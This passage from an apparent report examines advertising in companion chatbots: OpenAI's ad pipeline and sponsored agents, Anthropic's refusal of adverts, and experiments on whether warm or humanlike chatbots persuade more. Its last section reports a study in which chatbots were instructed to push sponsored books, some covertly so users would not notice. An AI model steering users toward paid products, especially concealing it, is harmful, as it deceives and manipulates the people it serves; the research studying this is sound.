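Learning that a friend has been selling to you could hurt more than pressure from a salesman, because friends are supposed to act in your interests. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a mild version of this moral response. People who knew about the chatbot's instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. However, they had known the chatbot for only a few minutes, too short a time to form a friendship. Users also feel betrayed only if they discover the selling, so this reaction gives a company more reason to hide paid recommendations than to stop making them.

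### What brief encounters leave out

In all of these experiments, people briefly used a chatbot they had no attachment to, so the results don't measure the effects of months of attachment. After three months of conversation, a user would know what the companion can and can't do, which would correct many of the inflated expectations that hurt Jamie. Attachment could make a betrayal feel worse or make people quicker to forgive it. The personal details in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were also limited compared with what someone confides over months of conversation.

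Warmth may matter most when people cannot judge the arguments. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier work in which a warm manner nudged people to accept an AI's answers when they were very uncertain. Many purchases involve similar uncertainty. Few people can tell whether one mattress foam is better than another, so they have to decide whether to trust whoever says it is.

A bond could also increase sales by getting more people to listen, without making any argument more convincing. Suppose a pitch persuades one in ten of the people who read it to the end. If 5% of strangers read that far, it sells to 5 people in every thousand. If 20% of a companion's users do, the same pitch sells to 20.

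## The view that labelled and separate advertising is acceptable

A company could keep sales pitches out of its companion chatbot's replies, whether users buy because they like the companion or because it gives them good reasons. It would sell space beside the conversation, label it as advertising and give advertisers no say in what the chatbot writes. Newspapers have long worked this way. A mattress firm can buy the space next to a column on insomnia, and readers can still trust the column as long as the firm did not pay for a mention in it.

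OpenAI committed itself to this arrangement in January 2026, about three weeks before its first adverts appeared. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists five principles. Under these principles, adverts should support the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone. They do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI always labels them and keeps them separate. The company keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data. Users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for their adverts, and they always have a way to avoid adverts. OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

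### Paying for free use

OpenAI's main argument for adverts is that they let people use ChatGPT without paying. In a January post, the company warned that unequal access to AI could reinforce existing divides. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had once called adverts a "last resort", but the trade publication Storyboard18 reported that he now cited the immense cost of running the systems and the need to serve people who would rather not pay.

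Investors make the same case more bluntly. In *Of course they're putting ads in AI*, Kim (2026) wrote that 5 to 10% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users pay for it, and argued that people who want help with an email or a recipe will never see enough value in a subscription. Kim works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and ends by inviting founders of AI advertising companies to get in touch, so the essay is partly meant to find investments.

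The argument has some merit for companion chatbots. A person who talks to a chatbot most evenings is expensive to serve and may have nobody else to talk to. Anthropic's February 2026 statement rejecting adverts, *Claude is a space to think*, mentions early research in which people found support from AI that they could not get elsewhere. A subscription fee would exclude some of those people.

OpenAI also lets people on the free plan switch adverts off. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. This makes the trade-off unusually clear. But someone who talks for hours will reach the lower message limit far more often than someone who asks for recipes, and ChatGPT may then show a banner offering an upgrade or the return of adverts. An attached user would have to make that choice in the middle of a conversation, when it is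 hard to consider it carefully.

It is less clear how much free use the adverts pay for. At the $3 billion annualised rate that OpenAI's finance chief gave after Cyber Monday, they would bring in about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Americans on Go, the cheapest paid plan, pay $96 a year and also see adverts. The average is crude because some users never see adverts and others live where OpenAI has only just begun to sell them. But unless a free user costs very little to serve, adverts so far cover only part of the cost of free use.

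### Offers people might want

Defenders also argue that relevant adverts are useful to people. OpenAI points out that people often use ChatGPT while comparing options or working towards a decision, when it may be worth hearing about an unfamiliar product. Kim claims that the average Instagram user finds its adverts "ridiculously useful", but cites no survey.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* cites an Ipsos survey in which nearly two-thirds of American adults said that adverts in AI search make them trust the results less. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its adverts had had no impact on "consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. Both could be true, since people often dislike advertising in general but keep using the service. But OpenAI did not define its metrics, and a low dismissal rate could also mean that users didn't look at the adverts.

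A chatbot that knows someone well could find offers that suit them better. But OpenAI, to its credit, keeps adverts out of conversations about health and mental health, so the usefulness of relevant offers cannot justify adverts in many of the most personal conversations.

### How an advert reaches the screen

Whether a chatbot's advice stays honest depends partly on how the company builds its advertising system. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's design, in which ads are separate from the system that generates answers. Under that design, if someone asks how to furnish a small bedroom, ads play no part in generating the answer.

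1. The advertising system reads the conversation. It turns the context into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. If the user has left personalisation on, it may also use past chats and memory.
2. It retrieves candidates by looking for adverts whose embeddings are close to those of the conversation, perhaps for beds and lamps. The search is approximate, which makes it fast. Advertisers can help the matching by supplying "context hints", descriptions of the conversations in which their product might be relevant.
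3. A language model that OpenAI has trained further for this job interprets the chat and nominates adverts from among the candidates. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that it interprets intent across several turns, so a remark about having nowhere to put clothes might lead it to nominate a bed with drawers.
4. Filters check each advert's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting, manage budgets and remove duplicates.
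5. An auction, and not the language model, settles the placement and the price.
6. A last check can suppress an advert that is inappropriate or arrives too late. ChatGPT shows the winner below its reply, with a neutral introduction written by a different model.

OpenAI's auction considers both relevance and what advertisers bid. Online advertising systems commonly combine the two by multiplying the bid by the chance of a click, though OpenAI may use another method. If a furniture shop bids $3 a click and the system expects 2% of viewers to click, each view is worth 6 cents. If a mattress brand bids $5 and the system expects 1% to click, each view is worth 5 cents, so the furniture shop wins despite its lower bid.

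OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the version for advertisers, recommends a range that includes those bids and explains that advertisers can also have the system aim for purchases or other outcomes. OpenAI reported in August that most campaigns either bid for clicks or aimed at outcomes. An advert can therefore do well because it suits the user or because it attracts clicks, and the auction may not distinguish between the two.

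### What the separation covers

If OpenAI runs the system as described, a mattress brand cannot pay to have ChatGPT recommend its product. The models and code that choose adverts are separate from those that write replies. By default ChatGPT cannot see the adverts, so a user who wants its opinion of one has to share it first. This separation rules out hidden paid recommendations, the most deceptive way to sell through a companion.

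NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users cannot check whether somebody has subtly tweaked a chatbot's answers to favour a product, because they have no access to the training data or process. Researchers could put the same questions to accounts with and without adverts and compare the replies. This would catch a bias confined to accounts with adverts but miss one that OpenAI had trained into the model for everybody.

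Adverts do not shape ChatGPT's replies, but the replies help to choose the adverts, because OpenAI lists "personalized model responses" among the signals its advertising system can use. When ChatGPT suggests a bed with drawers, it creates an opportunity to advertise one, though no advertiser has asked it to. A company that tuned its chatbot for advertising income could end up with a model that creates such opportunities more often. OpenAI's promise to optimise answers for helpfulness would forbid this, but running the adverts on separate systems would not prevent it, because the bias would come from how the chatbot was trained.

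Keeping adverts away from sensitive topics is difficult too. The NYU Stern centre asks how a language model can reliably pick out such topics among billions of personal questions. Someone furnishing a bedroom may have just left a partner, and may talk about both shelves and grief in the same conversation. Zoe Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned on the day the adverts launched. According to The Next Web, she called ChatGPT's logs "an archive of human candor that has no precedent" and objected that OpenAI has to process them to place relevant adverts, even if advertisers never see them.

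Adverts may also come to look less separate to users than they are in the code. 최 reports that OpenAI is introducing a feature that adjusts an advert's wording to the context of the conversation. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) adds that the company may modify headlines and translate text to make adverts more relevant. The more an advert resembles the reply above it, the more users depend on the label to tell the two apart. It takes experiments to show how well labels do this.

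In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) found the original format "harmless enough", but compared it with the simple adverts that Google and Facebook started with. Battelle also noticed that OpenAI had reserved the right to add formats and build new ways for businesses to interact with users. OpenAI announced one seven months later.

### Adverts that hold a conversation

Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* (2026) reported that Juozas Kaziukėnas found a new campaign type called "Agent" in OpenAI's software for advertisers in late July 2026. OpenAI announced it in September as Sponsored Agents, which are adverts that open a chat with a business's agent instead of its website.

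Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026) explains how a business sets up its agent. OpenAI's software first builds a profile from the business's website, including the questions customers tend to ask. The business then adds its own instructions, a product list, connections to live data and forms that collect customers' details. The person with the small bedroom could tell a furniture shop's agent that the room is two metres wide, ask which beds would fit and follow a link to buy one.

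This may well serve the user better than a slogan and a picture, which cannot answer a question about the width of a room. It may also sell more. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* reports that Smartly, an advertising technology firm that works with OpenAI, offers a similar format on Meta's platforms and says it produces five times more sales than Meta's basic adverts. But Smartly profits from the format, and the figure does not show how much of the difference comes from the conversation.

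Some of the separation remains, because an advertiser sees only the messages that the user sends to it directly. A mattress brand would therefore not see what a user had confided to the chatbot over three months of late-night conversations, though the user might repeat some of it to the brand. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing the format as a chance for people to explain what matters to them, and those explanations go to the seller.

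Inside the new chat, however, the promise that adverts do not influence answers no longer protects the user, because the answers themselves are advertising. The business supplies instructions that shape every reply, much as a company could add a sales line to a companion's persona. The user has to rely on the label instead, and must keep it in mind throughout the conversation, whereas they only have to notice a banner's label once. They also have to do this in the same app where they usually get advice from ChatGPT.

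Defenders could answer that people cope with commercial persuasion in shops, where the setting keeps reminding them that the staff want a sale. A label beside every reply might give them a similar reminder in a chat.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took the opposite position on 4 February 2026. It promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers, and that the answers would include no product placements users hadn't asked for. In its main example, a user has trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore causes such as stress, habits and surroundings, while one with advertising would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. Anthropic grants that helping the user and making a sale are often compatible.

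That example counts only against adverts that influence the answers, which OpenAI also rejects. Anthropic offers two other arguments against separate adverts. The first is that they give a company an incentive to make people stay longer and return more often, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. The second is that advertising tends to spread once revenue targets depend on it, blurring boundaries that were clear at the start.

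OpenAI's record gives some support to the prediction that adverts will spread. The company began in February with a sponsored link below ChatGPT's answer, and by October it was also testing sponsored agents and adverts that appear while ChatGPT generates a picture. However, OpenAI had said from the start that it would add formats, and it maintains that every advert is still labelled and kept outside ChatGPT's answers. Ten months is too short to know whether the labelling and separation will last.

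Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot* reports that Anthropic launched a multimillion-dollar campaign against ChatGPT's adverts at the same time as its pledge. Anthropic accepts that other companies might reasonably decide differently and that adverts users choose to see might avoid some of the problems. It also promises to explain itself if it ever revisits the policy.

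### Profiting from attachment

The point about engagement is the most serious objection to the newspaper model, especially for companions. A company can label every advert, keep adverts out of the replies and still earn more as its users grow more attached, because attached users come back and see more adverts. The price of ChatGPT's adverts fell in the spring to $25 per thousand views, or 2.5 cents a view. At that price, a user who sees four adverts a night brings in about $3 a month, and one who stays twice as long and sees eight brings in about $6. A kind reply that keeps someone talking therefore helps to sell the advertising space below it, even if the reply itself contains no advert.

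Charging advertisers by the click weakens the link between time spent and revenue, since another hour of conversation earns nothing from such an advert unless the user clicks. OpenAI addresses the link more directly by promising not to optimise for time spent. However, its principle does not mention how often people return, which Anthropic includes in its description of engagement, so a company could keep OpenAI's promise and still reward its staff for daily visits. A company could also produce attachment unintentionally if it tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that users rate most highly, since that may be the one they bond with most easily.

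Dropping adverts would not remove the motive to profit from users' attachment. Kim names coding and companionship as the two uses of AI that people have shown they will pay for. A flat subscription gives a company less reason to prolong conversations, since longer ones cost more to serve and bring in no extra money, but it gives a strong reason to discourage cancelling. At $9.99 a month, a user who stays for two years pays about $240, compared with $20 from one who leaves after two months. Defenders of labelled adverts can fairly reply that the objection is therefore to profiting from attachment, whether advertisers or users pay, and that a companion funded by advertisers at least does not have to ask the user for anything.

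## Does a friend-like manner sell more?

Critics of companies that profit from attachment worry partly that attached users are easier to sell to. In experiments testing parts of this idea, a friendly or humanlike manner often changed how people felt about a chatbot but seldom changed what they decided. However, almost all participants were new to the chatbot, and few had any money at stake.

### Friend or shop assistant

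One experiment compared a chatbot acting as a friend with one acting as a shop assistant. For *Friend vs. Sales Assistant*, the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions worked with researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig to show 1,000 people in Germany a short video of a chatbot conversation about a raincoat. Half saw a casual, supportive "shopping companion" that focused on the customer's preferences for price and colour. The other half saw a representative of a fictional shop, whose avatar was older and wore a uniform. Both chatbots gave the same information about the raincoat.

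People who watched the friend-like chatbot reported a stronger intention to buy the raincoat. They also found the chatbot more convenient and rated its service more highly. They were slightly more willing to pay for such a chatbot, although most people did not want to pay for one. But their sense of a relationship with the chatbot was not significantly stronger. With 500 people in each group, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so any difference in closeness was probably small. It is therefore hard to attribute the extra interest in the raincoat to friendship.

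A simpler explanation is that the shop assistant was pushy. It warned of limited stock and prompted the customer to buy, while the friend did neither. The experiment therefore compared soft selling with hard selling as much as it compared a friend with a stranger. A companion app could also have the friend mention that only three mattresses are left, and the results don't show how people would respond to that. Participants also watched somebody else's conversation rather than talking to either chatbot themselves, and then rated their own intentions on a seven-point scale.

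Other research suggests that humanlike design can create a bond. *I Like Your Suggestion!* (2020), a study of shopping by voice assistant, found that an assistant's humanlikeness causes people to feel a parasocial relationship with it. A voice may create a bond better than a video of a text chat. But a bond is only one of the links between a humanlike cue and a sale.

### Warmth with the arguments held constant

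*Personalized to Persuade* controls the conversation's content more tightly. Its 407 British participants read about Harborview, a fictional city that needed flood barriers, where experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. The participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant, built on GPT-5.4, that used a fixed set of arguments to suggest that the experts had exaggerated.

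The researchers made half of the assistants warm, with emojis, friendly greetings and praise for the participant's questions. Independently, they had half explain their points in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Someone selling through a companion would presumably want both features.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth on its own made the fall in confidence about 7 points smaller, and so did tailoring. An assistant with both features was 3.6 points behind the plain one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that praise and personal references may have alerted people that the assistant was trying to persuade them, which is what Friestad and Wright's model would predict. Decisions hardly varied. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it, whichever assistant they talked to.

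This counts somewhat against the idea that warmth sells, but it isn't strong evidence that warmth puts people off. The effects on confidence were smaller than the study could reliably detect, with p-values from 0.017 to 0.033, so a repeat might well find smaller effects. The plain assistant was already fairly warm, with an average warmth rating of 4.5 out of 7. The study therefore compared an ordinary, pleasant chatbot with one that opened with "Great question" and added emojis, and neither sounds much like a companion that remembers details about a user's family.

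Changing how people feel about a chatbot may also affect their behaviour in ways a seller doesn't expect. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked to one of eight chatbots that asked for charitable donations. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The combination of these traits did not affect donation decisions. The pessimistic chatbots left people feeling worse and seemed less trustworthy and less competent, but people who talked to them tended to donate more.

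In the same experiment, participants who trusted their chatbot more were more likely to donate. But the pessimistic manner lowered trust and, if anything, raised donations, perhaps because gloomy messages made the need seem greater. The correlation therefore doesn't show that making a chatbot more trustworthy would raise donations. Many researchers who study friendly chatbots measure trust and assume that sales will follow, which is risky for the same reason.

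A smaller experiment, reported in Oleksa's Leiden bachelor's thesis *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (2026), varied the kind of language that companions use. It gave 108 people four moral dilemmas and measured how far they moved towards a chatbot's advice. For example, someone who answered 40 on a scale, then changed to 50 after the chatbot advised 80, had moved a quarter of the way. One chatbot expressed care and sympathy, another talked about what "we" should do, and a third was neutral. Neither friendly style made people follow the advice significantly more than the neutral one.

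However, Oleksa's participants barely noticed any difference between the three styles, so the thesis provides little evidence of what noticeable warmth would do. The result for "we" language does fit the old teammate study, in which a team name had no detectable effect.

### Seeming human

A chatbot can also seem humanlike without being especially friendly. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) paid 790 people $2 each to talk to a chatbot that asked them to give some of the payment to the charity Save the Children. To test the effect of seeming human, they showed the name "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)" beside its messages. Overall, 45% donated, compared with 54% in earlier research that used human persuaders.

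The label was meant to control whether people thought Jessie was human, but it had almost no effect. About 36% of those who saw "Jessie (bot)" thought they were talking to a person, as did 34% of those who saw plain "Jessie". Shi and colleagues therefore compared people by what they believed. Those who thought Jessie was human were more likely to donate, a difference roughly equivalent to donation rates of 52% and 41%.

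This comparison is much weaker than the randomized one it replaced. People who are more trusting, or whose conversation happened to go smoothly, may be more likely both to take a chatbot for a human and to give to charity. When Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis using only people who believed the label they saw, "Jessie (bot)" seemed to reduce donations. But that analysis selects people by belief, keeping about a third of one group and two thirds of the other, so it is largely the same comparison.

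One of their findings matters more for companions, whose users generally know they are talking to a machine. Some versions of Jessie asked personal questions, such as whether the participant had children. These questions helped only when people thought a human was asking. This finding also depends on what people happened to believe, but it doesn't support the idea that a chatbot can raise money by asking personal questions of people who know it is a machine.

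Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed research on what makes people trust AI. They selected 33 of 1,565 articles published since 2023, and only five of the 33 dealt with humanlike qualities. Four of the five were experiments, and their results were mixed. In one, a mismatch between a system's voice and its appearance did not change how much people trusted it. Another found that people trusted humanlike explanations no more than other explanations. In a third, presenting an adviser as human affected whether people took its advice, but the effect appeared only after the researchers controlled for how competent the adviser seemed.

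In the remaining experiment, people trusted a humanlike chatbot more when it was warm than when it was competent, and the reverse was true of a machinelike one. The fifth study questioned people who already used a voice assistant, and those who thought of it as more humanlike had more faith in its integrity. Humanlikeness may build trust over time, or people may come to see an assistant they trust as more like a person.

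Abramson and colleagues conclude that humanlike design has no clear causal effect on trust in controlled settings. This describes the results fairly, but the studies averaged only 197 participants. An experiment that splits 197 people into two equal groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. A humanlike manner could have a smaller effect that is still worth a lot to a company with millions of users. Most of the 33 studies also measured trust only by asking people about it.

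An older and much larger body of work reached a different conclusion. Oleksa cites a meta-analysis by Blut and colleagues of more than 100 studies of robots, chatbots and virtual agents. It found that seeming human reliably increased people's trust in a system and their intention to use it. Much of that evidence comes from systems with faces, voices or bodies, which a text companion may lack. Intending to use a chatbot is also different from buying what it recommends.

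Surveys of shoppers tend to produce the most favourable results. Li and Huang (2024), in *The Impact of Virtual Streamer Anthropomorphism on Consumer Purchase Intention*, questioned 503 Chinese consumers about the computer-generated presenters who sell products in live videos. People who found the presenters more humanlike in appearance or emotion were more inclined to buy. Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI virtual streamers in sustainable food marketing*, surveyed 392 people in three waves. Consumers who saw a presenter as more humanlike trusted the food it was selling more, but did not rate its value significantly higher.

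Neither survey varied the presenter. Someone who enjoys these videos may rate everything about them highly, including how human the presenter seems and how tempting the product is. Shan and colleagues spaced their questions over three waves, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### People who respond more

Average effects could be small because friendliness works on some people and not on others. Bickmore and Cassell's chatty virtual estate agent, REA, gained trust only from extroverts, and Crolic and colleagues found that a humanlike manner was harmful when customers were angry. A company that knows its users could choose which of them to approach in a friendly way.

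People who distrust other people may be easier for a chatbot to persuade. *Who Or What to Believe* (Touré-Tillery and McGill, 2011) reports four studies in which participants read a message from either a human or a talking object. In one, the same text came from a car or its human advertiser. People with little trust in others liked the car more, and were more likely to buy it, when the car delivered the message. More trusting people responded about equally to both. The researchers found the same pattern with a brand of dental floss and with a talking disease, which frightened distrustful people more than the same warning from university authorities did.

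In a talk described in the Becker Friedman Institute's *Trust and the Differential Influence of Human and Anthropomorphized Spokespersons*, McGill explained the result by saying that people who don't trust other people hold being human against a speaker, and a talking muffin doesn't have that disadvantage. McGill also noted that people rarely bother to argue with a muffin.

If distrust of people leads some users to companions, those users may also be unusually open to a companion's recommendations. But the talking car was compared with a human advertiser. Researchers need to know whether a friendly chatbot sells more than a plain one, which also has the advantage of not being human.

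Loneliness has a less straightforward effect. At the same conference session as Touré-Tillery and McGill, Claus and Warlop reported that people who tended to feel lonely preferred humanlike products. But the preference reversed when the researchers first made participants feel excluded by a group, especially among the lonelier participants. Someone who has just gone through a break-up could resemble either the lonely people or the excluded ones, so it is risky to assume that rejection always makes people easier to sell to.

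Uncertainty may also make people more responsive to a friend-like manner. In the same session, Jiang, Hoegg and Dahl reported that describing a product in human terms, such as "little guy", made people keener on unfamiliar products such as a concept phone, but made no difference for a nightlight or a scuba mask. Oleksa found a similar pattern in the Leiden data: people who were unsure of their first answer followed the warm chatbot's advice more than the neutral one's. That was an exploratory result from a small sample, and such results often fail to replicate.

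In the Harborview experiment, however, warmth made the assistant slightly less persuasive, even though participants knew nothing about the flood barriers and so should have been uncertain. Perhaps they did not care enough for their uncertainty to matter, since the city was imaginary and a bad decision would not affect them. People choosing a $900 mattress are unsure about something that will affect them, and nobody has tested warmth in quite that situation.

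### A month with a warmer chatbot

Those experiments mostly lasted a few minutes. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots that sought a relationship to different degrees. The participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal and emotional matters and others about politics. Some of the chatbots could remember earlier conversations.

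To vary the chatbot's manner, the researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1 that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour. This behaviour included humour, simulated feeling, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They added or subtracted the pattern at different strengths to produce five versions, from cold and formal to intensely warm. This works better than telling a model to be friendly, because users can change its manner less easily through conversation.

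In Kirk and colleagues' study, relationship-seeking chatbots clearly increased attachment, measured on scales of 0 to 100. Compared with people who had the colder versions, users felt about 10 points better understood, were 6 points sadder when the conversations ended, and placed the chatbot 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. Reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, rose by only 2.7 points.

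Users did not find the warmer chatbots more helpful. The difference was 0.2 points, with a plausible range of about −1.9 to 2.3. If a companion does sell more after a month, it is probably not because users think its help is better. They might buy to please it, or because they listen for longer.

The study also shows why brief experiments mismeasure the effect of friendliness. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of the conversations grew over the same period, and it grew faster among users of the warmer chatbots. A one-session experiment therefore tests a friendly chatbot when its advantage in engagement is largest, before much attachment has formed. Such an experiment will overstate the effect of friendliness if people buy because they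 enjoy the conversation, but understate it if they buy because they are attached.

Moderate friendliness worked best. The warmest version was less appealing and produced less attachment than a milder one. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 chatbots released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the most effective level of friendliness. This complicates any comparison between a companion and a "neutral" assistant, because the assistant may be close to that level too.

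Participants could easily tell whether their chatbot remembered them, but remembering had little effect on most measures of attachment. Most of the difference in attachment came from how the chatbot talked. Four weeks may be too short for memory to deepen a bond, and memory could still help a seller choose what to recommend.

Kirk and colleagues did not try to sell anything, but they did measure whether people intended to seek AI companionship, which is the closest they came to measuring future custom. That intention was about 6 points higher after a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the chatbot's manner made no detectable difference to their intention a month later. There is therefore better evidence that companions create demand for companionship than for unrelated products such as mattresses. This makes it more plausible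 that attachment helps sell the paid voice tier, although people in the study only reported an intention and paid nothing.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies includes a controlled attempt to sell by a chatbot that people have a relationship with. An experiment that did would need four groups. Half of the participants would have a companion and half a neutral assistant. Within each half, the chatbot would promote a particular product to only some people. The table shows made-up results for the share of people who choose that product.

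| | Without promotion | With promotion | Effect of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 25% | 55% | 30 points |
| Companion | 25% | 60% | 35 points |

The rates with promotion are realistic for a persuasive chatbot. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports that about 61% of people chose a promoted book when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and 55.5% did so when the researchers also warned them and labelled the promoted products.

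The difference between the two promotion effects, 35 − 30 = 5 points, measures how much the friend-like manner strengthens promotion. The groups without promotion are necessary because the companion might affect choices even when it isn't promoting anything. Suppose that 30% of the companion's users would have chosen the product without promotion, perhaps because they were in a better mood. Promotion would then add 30 points in both rows. A researcher who looked only at the 60% and the 55% would wrongly conclude that the friend-like manner had made the sales pitch stronger.

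An experiment large enough to find a 5-point difference would be expensive. Each person either chooses the product or doesn't, so a group's choice rate p has a variance of p × (1 − p) divided by the number of people in the group. The uncertainties of all four groups add up:

- The two groups without promotion contribute 0.25 × 0.75 each, or 0.375 together.
- The neutral assistant with promotion contributes 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475.
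- The companion with promotion contributes 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24.

The total is 0.8625. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the difference has to be 2.8 times its standard error. Each group therefore needs 2.8² × 0.8625 ÷ 0.05², or about 2,700 people, which makes about 10,800 in all.

Smaller effects take far more people to detect. A 10-point difference would take about 670 people per group, and a 2-point difference about 17,000. The margins of error in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* suggest that it had roughly 400 people in each group. An experiment of that size would have about a one in five chance of detecting a 5-point difference, so a null result would be very weak evidence against a difference that large.

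A researcher could run the experiment with fewer people by picking the promoted products at random. If users choose from a list, and the software promotes a random quarter of it to each person, then without promotion people would choose one of those products 25% of the time, whatever chatbot they had. The experiment would no longer need the two groups without promotion. Two groups of about 1,500 would be enough, which cuts the total from 10,800 to about 3,000. The drawback is that choosing from a list is quite unlike hearing about a product from a companion during a late-night conversation.

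Both chatbots would need to make the same case for the product. If the companion wrote longer replies or included more facts, its extra sales might come from its arguments, as Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments suggest. The neutral assistant should also be on the user's side, unlike the shop assistant in the raincoat video. Rhee and Choi's (2020) study of voice assistants is a better model, because it compared a friend with a secretary. Participants should choose between the product and real money, so that anyone who agrees with the chatbot out of politeness gives up the money.

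A study would have to let the relationship form before the sales pitch. Kirk and colleagues showed that this is feasible, since 89% of their participants completed the four weeks. Some people would still drop out, and those who dislike the companion's manner would probably leave the companion group first. Counting only those who remained would make the companion look more persuasive than it was. Researchers would therefore have to count everyone they assigned, including those who left before the pitch.

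Even this experiment would assign companions to people who had not asked for them. To study people who chose their companion, a researcher could recruit existing users and randomly assign each one a recommendation from either their own companion or an unfamiliar assistant. Comparing their results with those of people who were assigned a companion would show how much choosing one matters.

The design works better for a mattress than for the voice tier, because the voice tier gives the user more of the companion itself. If companion users bought the voice tier more often, it might simply be because it is worth more to them.

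To run the four-group experiment, academic researchers would have to recruit 10,800 people and pay them for a month. Character.AI could run it on about one in 1,900 of its monthly users, many of whom have already formed a relationship with a chatbot, and would not have to publish the result.

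## Do people notice, and do labels help?

A companion's friendliness could also help a seller by making a sales pitch harder to recognise. But in shopping experiments, most people were bad at recognising pitches even from a chatbot they had just met, which limits how much friendliness could add. Labels make more people aware that the chatbot is selling, but have had much less effect on what they choose.

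### Choosing a book

The most thorough of these experiments is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Software picked a random fifth of the books that each person saw and treated them as sponsored. People unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

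One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, assigned at random: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3. For one of these groups, the chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For another, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third group used the same persuasive chatbot, but the researchers warned them that it would promote some products, and those books had a "Sponsored" label beside them. The researchers told the last group's chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

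After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. They then answered a survey on whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering and, if so, which products the chatbot or search page had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the products they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again.

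| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

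Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference to sales of sponsored books unless the chatbot was told to persuade. The books then sold because of what the chatbot wrote about them, and all five models were about equally persuasive.

With the warning and labels, the share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Labels could still have an effect, because the published margins of error are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, and Salvi and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect differences of 10 points. They also recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison slightly weaker. But even if labels cut the figure by 12 points, nearly half of the people who saw them would still have chosen a sponsored book, more than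 twice the rate expected by chance.

Concealment reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7% and cut detection accuracy by about half. A company that feared being caught might accept the lost sales, particularly if it expected to talk to the same customers again.

Only 30% to 39% of participants in each group kept the book they had chosen when they could have a dollar instead. The rates did not differ significantly between groups, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that persuasion had produced real conviction. It could equally mean that many people didn't care which book they got and so were easy to steer. Someone choosing a $900 mattress has more reason to resist. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, which removed a shopper's simplest defence.

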